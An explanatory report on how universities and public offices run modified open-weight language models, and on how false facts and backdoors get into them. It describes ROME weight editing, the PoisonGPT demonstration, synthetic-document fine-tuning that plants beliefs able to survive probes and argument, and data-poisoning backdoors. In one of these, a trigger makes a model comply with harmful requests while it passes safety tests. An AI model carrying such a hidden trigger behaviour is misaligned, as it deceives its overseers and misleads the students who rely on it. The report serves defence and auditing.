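# Trusting fine-tuned open-weight language models: origin checks, testing and use in education

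## What an institution takes on when it runs a modified open model

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI system whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen are among the best-known families. The owner of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT, keeps the weights and lets users reach the model only through a website or a programming interface. Universities, schools, companies and public offices run open-weight models in their own data centres, often using versions retrained or compressed by someone other than the original developer. An institution that does this takes on work that a commercial provider would otherwise do: choosing the model file, checking it, and answering for its output to the people who rely on it.

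Calling a model "open" means less than many users assume. The University of Duisburg-Essen tells its members in its guide *Chat AI* that the training data behind such models are usually inaccessible. In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Swissinfo reserves the term "open source" for models whose developers also publish the training code and information about the training data. Few models, among them the Swiss model Apertus, meet this definition.

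### From weights to an answer

A downloaded model is mostly a long list of numbers, called parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter. The download also includes a few short files, including a description of how the parameters are arranged in layers and a vocabulary of tokens, the words and word fragments the model uses to process text.

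Suppose a student types "The capital of the canton of Ticino is". The software cuts the sentence into tokens, swaps each token for a row of numbers, and passes the rows through a few dozen layers of arithmetic with the weights. The result is a score z for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here T is the temperature, a setting that some services let users change. GWDG's *Chat AI*, the user guide of a German academic computing centre, explains that values near 0 make the output more predictable and higher values make it more varied. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next. A well-trained model gives the first token of "Bellinzona" a high probability and the first token of "Lugano", the canton's largest city, a lower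 one.

The model does not look Ticino up anywhere in this procedure. It produces right and wrong answers by the same arithmetic, and both read equally well. An administrator cannot find errors by searching the model file, because no single number stands for Bellinzona. Each sentence in the training text changed a great many weights by a tiny amount, so the link between Ticino and its capital depends on unlabelled weights that also serve countless unrelated sentences. Researchers can recover part of what goes on inside a model, but no method lists the statements it will give as true. To learn what it answers on a subject, somebody has to ask it, and no test can cover every possible question.

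### What modifiers do to a base model

Here, "base model" means the published model that someone modifies, and "derivative" means the result. Researchers often use "base model" only for a model that has not been trained to follow instructions, but here it can also be a model like Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta has tuned for conversation. Four kinds of modification account for most derivatives of language models.

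Full fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. For each example, the training program compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual next token, then adjusts all the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Thousands of these steps can teach a model better German or the style of a law office. The program has no way to check whether an example is true, so someone can use the same procedure to plant a false statement or a hidden behavior.

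Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) gets a similar effect with far less computing. The modifier leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For example, a block of weights W might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or almost 16.8 million numbers. The modifier trains two smaller blocks, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and the model then uses W + BA in place of W. Together, A and B hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the original block. The modifier can share the adapter as a small separate file or add it permanently to the weights, which produces a file that looks like any other complete model.

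Merging combines the weights of two or more models of the same design without any training. The simplest method is to average the weights number by number. It is hard to predict which traits of each original model the merged model will keep.

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. *Building UniGPT* (Radas, Risse and Vogl, 2025) describes the usual step from 16 bits per weight to 8 or fewer. At 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, so the converter rounds each weight to the nearest one. This shrinks a model with 70 billion parameters from about 140 gigabytes to 35, which fits on a single graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory. *Building UniGPT* calls the loss in quality marginal, relying on the paper that introduced its compression method. Quantization doesn't train the model further, but it rewrites practically the whole file, so nobody can compare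 a quantized copy byte for byte with the developer's original.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) measured how common these practices are among 2,875 heavily downloaded models of all kinds, including image generators. Quantized models accounted for 12.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 3.8% in 2024. Models made with adapters and similar methods accounted for 8.8%, and merged models for 1.3%.

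### The hands a model passes through

Most of this traffic runs through model hubs, public sites for uploading and downloading models. The largest, Hugging Face (2026), reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models for 2025. Constellation Research (2026) quotes a Hugging Face count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen alone, with roughly 200 new ones a day during the first seven months of 2026.

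A modified model can itself be modified. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, drew family trees for 1.86 million models using the parent models listed in their Hugging Face entries. IBM's Granite 3.1 heads a family of 147 models over five generations. Eighteen derive directly from IBM's release, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by quantization, and all the later generations descend from two of the fine-tuned models. Someone who picks a model from the last generation is trusting several modifiers as well as IBM.

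The history of one model shows who these parties are. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B and published the weights. The company VAGOsolutions trained the model further for questions in German and released the result as SauerkrautLM. An older edition of GWDG's *Available Models* records that the GWDG, the computing centre of the University of Göttingen and the Max Planck Society, ran SauerkrautLM on its own machines. Universities such as Duisburg-Essen then opened the GWDG's service to their members, who saw only the model's name in a menu.

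A third party often quantizes or repackages a modified model for particular software before it reaches the host. Three such groups, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, together accounted for over 22% of recent downloads in the count by Longpre and colleagues. *FernUni LLM Experimental Infrastructure (FLEXI)* (Zesch, Hanses and colleagues, 2024) describes a server that its authors set up at the FernUniversität in Hagen, a German distance-learning university. The server's web interface allowed experiments with 16,848 models from Hugging Face in one such converted format. No university could vet that many models, and Hagen limited access to selected early adopters who knew about the models' shortcomings.

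### Three deployments

The GWDG's service, Chat AI, lets anyone with an account in the German Academic Cloud choose a model from a list. The GWDG relays messages to OpenAI and Anthropic for their commercial models and runs the other models on its own hardware. The motive, according to *Chat AI* (Doosthosseini, Decker and colleagues, 2024), was that institutions had to decide how far to let possibly foreign companies, such as OpenAI and Google, handle their data. A research computing centre already had the powerful processors needed to run models itself. Because of the concern about data, the service stores no chats on its servers.

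The current edition of GWDG's *Available Models* lists ten self-hosted models for conversation, all of them developers' own releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Z.ai. The only third-party derivative left is E5 Mistral 7B, which converts text into rows of numbers for search. Around mid-2025 the list still included another derivative, SauerkrautLM. The GWDG chooses models by demand, cost and benchmark scores, so the shift may owe more to better new releases than to any worry about derivatives.

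The University of Münster opened its own service, uniGPT, in May 2024. In *UniGPT Revisited*, Radas, Risse and Vogl (2026) name four motives: privacy and copyright, subscription costs, dependence on a single vendor, and the use of the models as a shared research resource. They compare the cost of a few hundred thousand euros of hardware and one full-time post with that of commercial subscriptions at about $20 per user a month. At that price, subscriptions for about 4,200 users would cost a million dollars a year, and the university has more than 50,000 members.

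The University of Münster trains no models itself, but its early models were derivatives in the strict sense because the team compressed them to 4 bits. The university's *Welcome to uniGPT* lists models from Mistral, Meta, Google and Alibaba, including MedGemma, Google's medical derivative of Gemma.

More than 99% of uniGPT's use now comes from other programs rather than people in the chat window. The university has built the models into its learning platform, its website system and a translation tool, and researchers send them documents in bulk, with peaks of 1.66 million requests in a day. This matters for trust because the university's safeguards depend on people reading the output. The University of Münster's *Terms of Use for the "UniGPT" Service* require users to verify the output carefully, which nobody does for a million answers a day.

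In the Swiss canton of Ticino, by contrast, fine-tuning is central to the project. The cantonal administration translates many confidential documents between Italian, German, French and other languages. Staff may use online translators such as DeepL, but must anonymize documents by hand where necessary. *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* (EPFL, 2026) describes the system meant to replace these tools. EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, helped develop Apertus, so it is not a neutral source. Artificialy, a local company, trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus in several stages on increasingly curated language data, ending with manually translated texts and human feedback. The canton's computing centre hosts the resulting model.

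On Artificialy's own benchmark, the model scored 90% before fine-tuning and 94% after. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus scored 92%. The canton planned to try the tool with about 100 employees before a wider release. Swissinfo later reported that the canton had decided to migrate to Apertus.

Rudi Belotti, who heads systems and user support at the computing centre, said another reason was that Apertus is open, so the canton can know what data went into it. That assurance covers only the base model. The canton depends on Artificialy's records to know what Artificialy added afterwards.

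### Where the data go and whether the answers are true

Data protection, cost and control are sound reasons to run a model locally. Zesch and colleagues point out that a closed model might change at any time, whereas a local one stays under the university's control. Test results for a local model therefore remain valid as long as the file and its settings stay the same.

None of these reasons bears on whether the answers are correct, and the icons that users see can make this easy to miss. According to the University of Bremen's *ChatAI*, a guide to the GWDG's service, a green lock marks models that the GWDG hosts itself, and a yellow warning icon marks external ones. The lock is about where the data goes, but a student could easily take it as a sign that the model's answers are reliable.

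An institution that wants to rely on the answers has three questions to settle:

1. Is this the file that the developer or modifier published?
2. What did its makers build it from, and how did they change it?
3. Are its answers true?

Confirming that a file is the published one takes different evidence from tracing the model's descent. An administrator can confirm the file by comparing it with something the publisher has vouched for, without prompting the model. Tracing descent requires records and tests on the weights, and the result matters in practice. In its older list, the GWDG noted censorship and political bias as limitations of DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, which DeepSeek had made from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, but it noted no limitations for Meta's original. Somebody who knew only that the model was "a Llama" would have missed the limitations DeepSeek had introduced.

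Testing whether a model's answers are true requires questions with known answers, and sometimes a check of the rest of the system. Swissinfo reports that when the Zurich agency Liip tried Apertus in a search tool for citizens, the tool gave an inaccurate figure for the city's population, partly because the retrieval software had failed to pick the most recent source.

A model can give unreliable answers even if its file is genuine. The GWDG currently offers DeepSeek V4 Flash, the developer's own release, with a warning that DeepSeek models reportedly give politically biased responses and censor topics the Chinese government considers sensitive. If an administrator found that the GWDG's copy matched DeepSeek's upload byte for byte, that would prove nobody had altered the file on the way to Göttingen. But the copy would also contain any slant in the weights DeepSeek published, so a student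 who asks about one of those topics may still get a slanted answer.

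## How false content is planted in a model

The slant in DeepSeek's answers was already there when the developer published the weights. Others can add a falsehood later by editing a small part of the weights directly, fine-tuning the model on documents that treat the falsehood as true, or training in a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. Models also get facts wrong without tampering, but the errors described here are deliberate.

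### Rewriting a single fact

A fact in a model can be edited even though no single weight stands for Bellinzona. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where in the network a model retrieves a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded the intermediate results in every layer. They then ran each sentence again with random noise added to the subject's name, which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one recorded result at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer.

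Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring just one of the model's original intermediate results, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that effect came from the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, which process each token separately. Meng and colleagues proposed that these blocks work like a lookup table, taking in a list of numbers that represents the subject (the key) and returning another list that represents something the model has learned about the subject (the value).

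Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the value for one key. A toy example with two-number keys shows how. Let the block's weights be W = [1 0; 0 1], with a semicolon between the two rows. This matrix returns every key unchanged, so the key k = (1, 0) gives the value (1, 0). An editor who wants k to give v = (0, 1) instead adds a correction:

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ

The gap between the wanted value and the current one, v − Wk, is (−1, 1). Multiplying it by kᵀ, which is k written as a row, gives [−1 0; 1 0]. Adding this to W gives Ŵ = [0 0; 1 1]. Now k gives (0, 1), as the editor wanted, and the key (0, 1) still gives (0, 1) because it has no overlap with k.

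In a real model, keys do overlap. The key (0.6, 0.8) points partly in the direction of k. It gave (0.6, 0.8) before the edit and gives (0, 1.4) after it, so an edit to one subject can disturb similar ones. ROME's full formula limits the damage:

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here C describes how the keys of ordinary text are distributed. Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia. C steers the correction away from directions that many other keys use. If C is the identity matrix and k has length 1, the formula reduces to the toy version. The editor finds k by averaging the block's internal signal for the subject's name over several short contexts. A program then finds v by searching for an output that makes the false answer probable. The only lasting change to the model is a single addition to one matrix.

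Meng and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 false statements in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI. After 99.9% of the edits, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. With reworded prompts, it did so 99.1% of the time. For related subjects, whose facts should have stayed the same, the model gave the true answer the higher probability 78.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% before any edit. Fine-tuning a single layer planted the statements just as reliably, but reduced the figure for related subjects to 10.3%.

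ROME edits work in only one direction. Editing a model to give Seattle a new landmark does not change the city it gives for that landmark, so changing both takes two edits. An edit can also produce errors that nobody planted. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text crediting him with the first vaccine. They warned that people could use direct editing to add malicious misinformation to a model.

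### PoisonGPT

In 2023 the company Mithril Security demonstrated such an attack. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe an imaginary scenario in which a school downloads GPT-J from Hugging Face to use as a chatbot for history lessons. A student asks who first set foot on the moon, and the chatbot names Yuri Gagarin, who became the first human in space in 1961 but never went to the moon. The model was real. Huynh and Hardouin had used ROME to plant the false answer, and the model still answered another question correctly.

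Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the edited model under the publisher name "EleuterAI", which leaves out the "h" in "EleutherAI". Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the real name, but a careless reader could still mistake the copy for the original. They called the impersonation optional, and someone could indeed publish the same file under an unremarkable name and present it as an improved GPT-J.

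They then compared the two models on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, and their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. ToxiGen has nothing to do with space travel, so the result shows that the edit left one unrelated ability intact. It does not support their broader claim that the model answers every prompt accurately except the target one. Meng and colleagues had already measured some damage to the same model's answers about related subjects.

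Hugging Face disabled the look-alike repository after Huynh and Hardouin had publicly said that the model was malicious, so the episode gives no evidence that the hub would have caught the file by itself. Mithril Security also had a commercial interest, since it used the article to invite readers to join the waiting list for AICert, its planned tool for proving where a model came from. That is a reason to give less weight to the article's more dramatic predictions, but the edit relied on a published method, and Huynh and Hardouin released their code.

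### How often edits succeed

GPT-J was already old by 2023 and had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, tried direct editing on five newer models that had this training. They planted everyday falsehoods, such as "Vaccines contain microchips", and specialist ones about chemistry, biology, geology, medicine and physics. For each falsehood they asked a direct question, a reworded one, and one that tested whether the falsehood carried over, for example from "vaccines" to "immunizations". The table gives the percentage of false answers after editing with ROME.

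| Model | Everyday: direct | Everyday: reworded | Everyday: carried over | Specialist: direct | Specialist: carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90 | 70 | 72 | 52 | 29 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85 | 40 | 55 | 83 | 17 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 73 | 54 | 53 | 58 | 13 |
| Alpaca 7B | 45 | 32 | 23 | 53 | 6 |
| Vicuna 7B | 75 | 47 | 49 | 80 | 13 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that everyday falsehoods are generally easier to plant than specialist ones. For ROME, the table supports this most clearly on the carried-over questions. On direct questions, ROME planted specialist falsehoods more often than everyday ones in Alpaca and Vicuna. The success rate also depends on the method. Fine-tuning a single layer planted 88% of the everyday falsehoods in Llama 3 8B but only 29% in Mistral 7B v0.1.

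The edits barely affected general performance. In the longer 2024 version of *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Llama 3 8B scored 62.4% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, before any edit and an average of 61.1% after an edit with ROME planted a falsehood. Scores were similar after edits that corrected a mistake, so a tester could not use them to tell a sabotaged model from a repaired one. Some edits affected answers beyond their target. After an edit planted a single sexist sentence, Llama 3 8B gave more biased answers about race, religion and sexual orientation as well as gender.

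Other researchers doubt that edited facts hold up in normal use. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, argue that the evaluation methods in earlier studies inflated the results. Under more realistic conditions, single edits succeeded only 38.5% of the time, and the methods failed drastically after 1,000 edits in a row. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) adds tests with negated questions and fact-checking, and finds that even leading methods often succeed through shortcuts. A model with such a shortcut might connect "vaccines" with "microchips" even when asked what vaccines do not contain.

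An edited model may later be fine-tuned, as many models on Hugging Face are. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) finds that edited facts survive this less well than the model's original knowledge. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) finds that edits made with a method called AlphaEdit fade more than those made with MEMIT, which applies ROME's idea to many facts at once. In one experiment with 1,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL, later fine-tuning on unrelated data even raised the edits' success rate by 3.37 percentage points. An institution therefore cannot count on its own fine-tuning to remove a falsehood planted earlier.

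### Fine-tuning on documents about an invented world

Direct editing mostly swaps one short answer for another. A modifier who wants a model to give reasons for a falsehood and use it in other tasks can fine-tune the model on many texts that present the falsehood as an ordinary fact. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied this method, known as synthetic document fine-tuning, to find out whether safety researchers could reliably control what a model treats as true. The results apply equally to someone with worse intentions.

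Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 24 false facts, one at a time, in four classes of plausibility. For each fact, they used a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact was true, with background, supporting arguments and consequences. An AI model turned this description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They then mixed these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained a LoRA adapter on the mixture.

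| Class | Example of a planted falsehood | Conflict with the model's earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Event before the training data end | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the event |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
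| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

The documents for one fact contained about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 to generate, or $16 with a cheaper model. Fewer documents were often enough. The false answers typically began to appear with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, though using more helped to plant blatant falsehoods.

#### Use in other tasks

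One planted fact was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. Slocum and colleagues left this temperature out of some of their test questions. They asked the model to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. Another AI model judged whether each response fitted the true fact or the false one.

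The fine-tuned models used the planted facts widely in such tasks. The main exception was blatant falsehoods. All the training documents were in English, but the models also gave the same false answers to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Variety in the documents mattered most for this kind of spread. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents for direct questions, but far less well for indirect ones.

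The apparent authority of the documents mattered much less. Replacing invented experts with well-known people and institutions made no difference. Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief in blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on its belief in the others. Someone who fine-tunes a model on false claims labelled as false cannot assume that the labels will keep those claims out of the model's answers.

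#### Challenge and longer reasoning

Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the planted claims would persist when challenged. They told a model that its recent training had contained something false and that it should answer from common sense. They asked it to find the errors in a text based on the planted claim. They also had a second AI model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. The plausible falsehoods mostly persisted, and the fine-tuned models' replies often defended them with details from the invented world.

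Blatant falsehoods held up less consistently. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but labeled it false when told to criticize a text that contained it. A tutor built on such a model could therefore teach the false law in an exercise and reject it in a discussion.

Longer reasoning did not help much either. Slocum and colleagues planted six falsehoods in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and told it to look for contradictions. False answers did not consistently become less frequent, and the model switched between the true and false claims during its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. In one case its reasoning mentioned that many people recommend 350°F for cakes, but it still ended with 450°F. Planted falsehoods were at least as persistent in larger models, up to 72 billion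 parameters, as in small ones. Slocum and colleagues caution that developers may train future models to question their own knowledge better, and today's strongest models are much more capable than the ones they tested.

#### Inside the model

A probe is a simple classifier trained to sort statements into true and false using a model's internal numbers. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on general knowledge, then tested them on the planted falsehoods and the facts these had replaced. The probes mostly classed the falsehoods as true and the facts as false. The main exceptions were again blatant falsehoods.

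In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes specifically to tell them apart. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, including subtle ones that had passed the ordinary test. They missed all the false events dated after the end of the training data and three of the five dated before it. This kind of probe, at least, could not distinguish the most plausible falsehoods from real knowledge.

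Whether a model "believes" such a statement is disputed. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that current measurements cannot distinguish a model that believes something from one that is pretending to. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the same concern and adds that a planted belief may depend on context. Slocum and colleagues offer a partial answer. When they told an unmodified model to pretend that a falsehood was true, it kept up the pretence on simple questions but dropped it when told to examine its reasoning. The fine-tuned models mostly continued to treat the falsehood as true when given the same instruction.

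Which side is right makes no difference to a student who gets a wrong answer about Roman concrete. Context matters more to the institution, because a falsehood may not appear in the setting where staff try out the model but may appear in the one where students use it.

Slocum and colleagues needed a separate fine-tuning run for each fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a method that needs only one run, which trains a model to treat any false facts in a marked part of its prompt as things it already knows. The method works nearly as well as separate training on some tests but falls short on others, and it improves with the number of facts used in training. It is meant to help auditors practise, but whoever controls such a model's prompt could change the falsehood without changing the weights again.

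### How deep a PoisonGPT-style edit goes

Slocum and colleagues tested direct editing on the same 24 facts, using AlphaEdit. They broke each invented world into single-sentence claims and edited those into the model. The results were poor in every kind of test. The edits often planted one detail or consequence of a story without the rest, and adding more edits did not consistently improve the results.

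PoisonGPT's edit was probably shallow too. This is an inference, because Slocum and colleagues used neither ROME nor GPT-J, and they planted whole stories, whereas Huynh and Hardouin changed one answer. But the claim that Gagarin landed on the moon is also blatantly false, and even fine-tuning on documents gave brittle results for claims of that kind. A student who copied the first answer into an essay without asking anything else would have missed the fair chance that a follow-up question about Apollo 11 or Neil Armstrong would produce a contradictory answer.

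This result does not necessarily conflict with that of Chen and colleagues, who found everyday falsehoods easier to plant than specialist ones, because the two groups measured different things. Chen and colleagues counted false answers to short questions and did not challenge those answers. Slocum and colleagues also checked whether a falsehood affected other tasks and withstood argument. An edit that produces false answers to short questions can easily fail these further checks.

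Schools and universities therefore face a worse risk than the Gagarin answer, which any history teacher would spot. A false claim about how Roman builders made concrete is harder to catch because it sounds reasonable, few readers know better, and a model fine-tuned on suitable documents may defend it when a student objects. This fine-tuning takes more work than a ROME edit, but the documents would cost a determined organization very little.

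### Backdoors

The planted facts described so far appear whenever someone raises the right subject. A backdoor, by contrast, depends on a cue called the trigger, and the model behaves normally in most cases, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains. The trigger can be a phrase that no ordinary user would type, so staff could ask thousands of sensible questions and never see the planted behavior.

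The trigger can be followed by almost any output, including a false statement. The experiments described below used output that was cruder and easier to measure. They planted it by poisoning the training data, which means slipping harmful examples into the material a model learns from. An attacker can do this without access to the finished weights, because developers gather much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

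In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) investigated how much poisoned text an attacker would need. Earlier work had assumed a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models safer because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger.

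The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data. Whether the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

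Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The model still refused such requests when the trigger was absent, so it would have scored well on a safety test that didn't include the trigger.

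None of these backdoors planted a fact, so the number 250 can't be assumed to apply to planted facts. Slocum and colleagues typically needed thousands of documents to displace something their model had already learned. Linking a meaningless trigger to gibberish displaces no existing knowledge, which may be why it takes fewer documents. The largest model in the backdoor experiments also had only 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open-weight models. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been distributed, so such training offers some protection but no guarantee.

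The result also limits what Ticino gains from the open training data behind Apertus. A few hundred bad documents in hundreds of billions of tokens are hard to find unless someone knows what to look for. A developer could miss them and publish the data and the model in good faith.

In 2026, the security companies ProjectDiscovery and Pillar Security, along with other studies, demonstrated backdoors both in the weights of open models and in the small files distributed with them. Markovic (2026) describes ProjectDiscovery's work in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, and Pillar Security describes its own in *From discovery to large scale validation*.

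### Demonstrations and real cases

Researchers made every planted fact and backdoor described above and published what they had done. They showed that the methods work, but did not estimate how often anyone uses them to deceive people.

There is much less evidence from outside the laboratory. Because editing methods are easy to apply, Chen and colleagues suspect in their 2024 version that people have already used them to put misinformation or bias into open models, but they cite no case. Tucker (2026), in *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it*, reports on actual attackers and quotes security professionals who describe a race to find and patch holes. This shows that attackers are interested in open AI systems, but an attacker who exploits a software flaw to steal data has no need to change a model's answers about history or medicine.

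The closest example from the universities described earlier is the GWDG's warning about DeepSeek's models. It concerns models in actual use, but it describes a broad slant in DeepSeek's own releases and does not establish the cause. DeepSeek may have trained the slant in on purpose, or the models may have picked it up from text that was already censored.

The same difficulty would arise with a single false statement in a derivative model. To show that someone planted it, an investigator would need to find the false answer, check that the base model does not give it, and rule out that fine-tuning produced it by accident. Few users have a reason to do this, and most would assume a wrong date or a strange claim about concrete was an ordinary mistake. Even if planted falsehoods were fairly common, few cases might be confirmed.

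## False answers without tampering

A derivative can give a wrong date even if no one tampered with it. Training only on true material can still cause errors on facts that the base model got right, and training on a few thousand examples of bad advice can change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. Merging or compressing models can turn a right answer into a wrong one when the two were almost equally likely. A derivative can also inherit the slant of the model it came from.

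### True course notes, worse answers

Suppose a university fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters on questions and answers from its course notes on Swiss history. Every answer is right. The model already knows some of them, such as the year of the federal constitution, 1848. Others appear nowhere on the web, such as the names of village officials that the lecturer found in an archive. Training treats both alike, so the university is in effect teaching the model to state officials' names it has no basis for.

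Researchers had long suspected that fine-tuning models on new facts leads them to give made-up answers. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, with simple questions such as "Where is Paris located?". To find out which questions the model could answer before fine-tuning, they sampled 170 answers to each, varying the worked examples in the prompt and the temperature. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the questions.

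They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They measured accuracy at the best stopping point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, and again after 50 passes, when the model reproduced every training answer. The test questions covered other facts, so the model had to rely on what it knew before this training.

| Facts in the training set | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes |
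|---|---|---|
| All known, but not reliably | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Half known, half unknown | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| All unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Training damaged solid knowledge more than the overall figures suggest. On questions that the original model had consistently answered correctly, the model trained only on unknown facts scored 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes.

Gekhman and colleagues summed up the pattern in a formula fitted to all their runs:

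accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown and the model learns all of that half, U is 0.5 and the predicted drop is 4.15 percentage points, compared with a measured drop of 4.2 in the table's middle row.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and at the best stopping point it had learned only a small fraction of the unknown ones. The university can avoid most of the harm by stopping training early, but then the model will not have learned about the village officials.

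### Which new facts do the damage

PaLM 2-S is an old, closed model, but the effect also occurs in open-weight ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B on 8,000 facts that each model knew and 8,000 that it did not. The smallest model's accuracy on other facts it already knew peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When it was trained only on known facts, its accuracy ended at 96%. The larger models followed the same pattern.

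Ordinary training data did less harm. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, the smallest model ended 7.4 points below its peak and 2.6 points below its starting score.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that when they taught a model invented facts about things with name-like labels, it forgot more of its existing knowledge as the number of facts grew. In their illustration, a model that has learned that the invented city of Bergadena is in Greece starts to make mistakes about Milan. With random codes as labels, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. Direct editing can also disturb a model's knowledge of similar subjects. Teaching a model about the lecturer's village officials, whose names resemble those of better-known Swiss politicians, is therefore riskier than teaching it a list of archive shelf marks.

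Training does particular harm when all the facts of one kind are new to the model. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used invented biographies with four kinds of fact: birth year, death year, university and main subject of study. When they replaced all the training facts of one kind with unknown ones, accuracy on that kind fell by more than half, and accuracy on real-world questions also fell. Even a small number of new facts did serious harm if the training set contained no known facts of the same kind.

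Researchers disagree about the cause. Gekhman and colleagues thought the model probably learns a habit of answering without any basis. But Kaplan and colleagues found that facts about random codes do less harm than facts about names, and the two should do equal harm if this habit were the main cause. Dang and colleagues found that training on new facts makes the model draw less on a person's name when it answers. In their tests, the errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording. That is compatible with interference between similar names, and both may be at work.

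### Ways to limit the damage

Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation as a remedy. The modifier first trains the model briefly on known facts and keeps a frozen copy. Further training then minimizes the usual prediction error plus a penalty that grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of the copy. This cut the drop in performance on known facts from about 15 points to about 2, while the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. LoRA, which a university would probably choose for its low cost, did little to prevent the drop.

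Someone fine-tuning a model only to give it a new style or format can train just the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and freeze the rest. With this method, accuracy on known facts stayed at 93%, but the model learned only 1% of the new facts.

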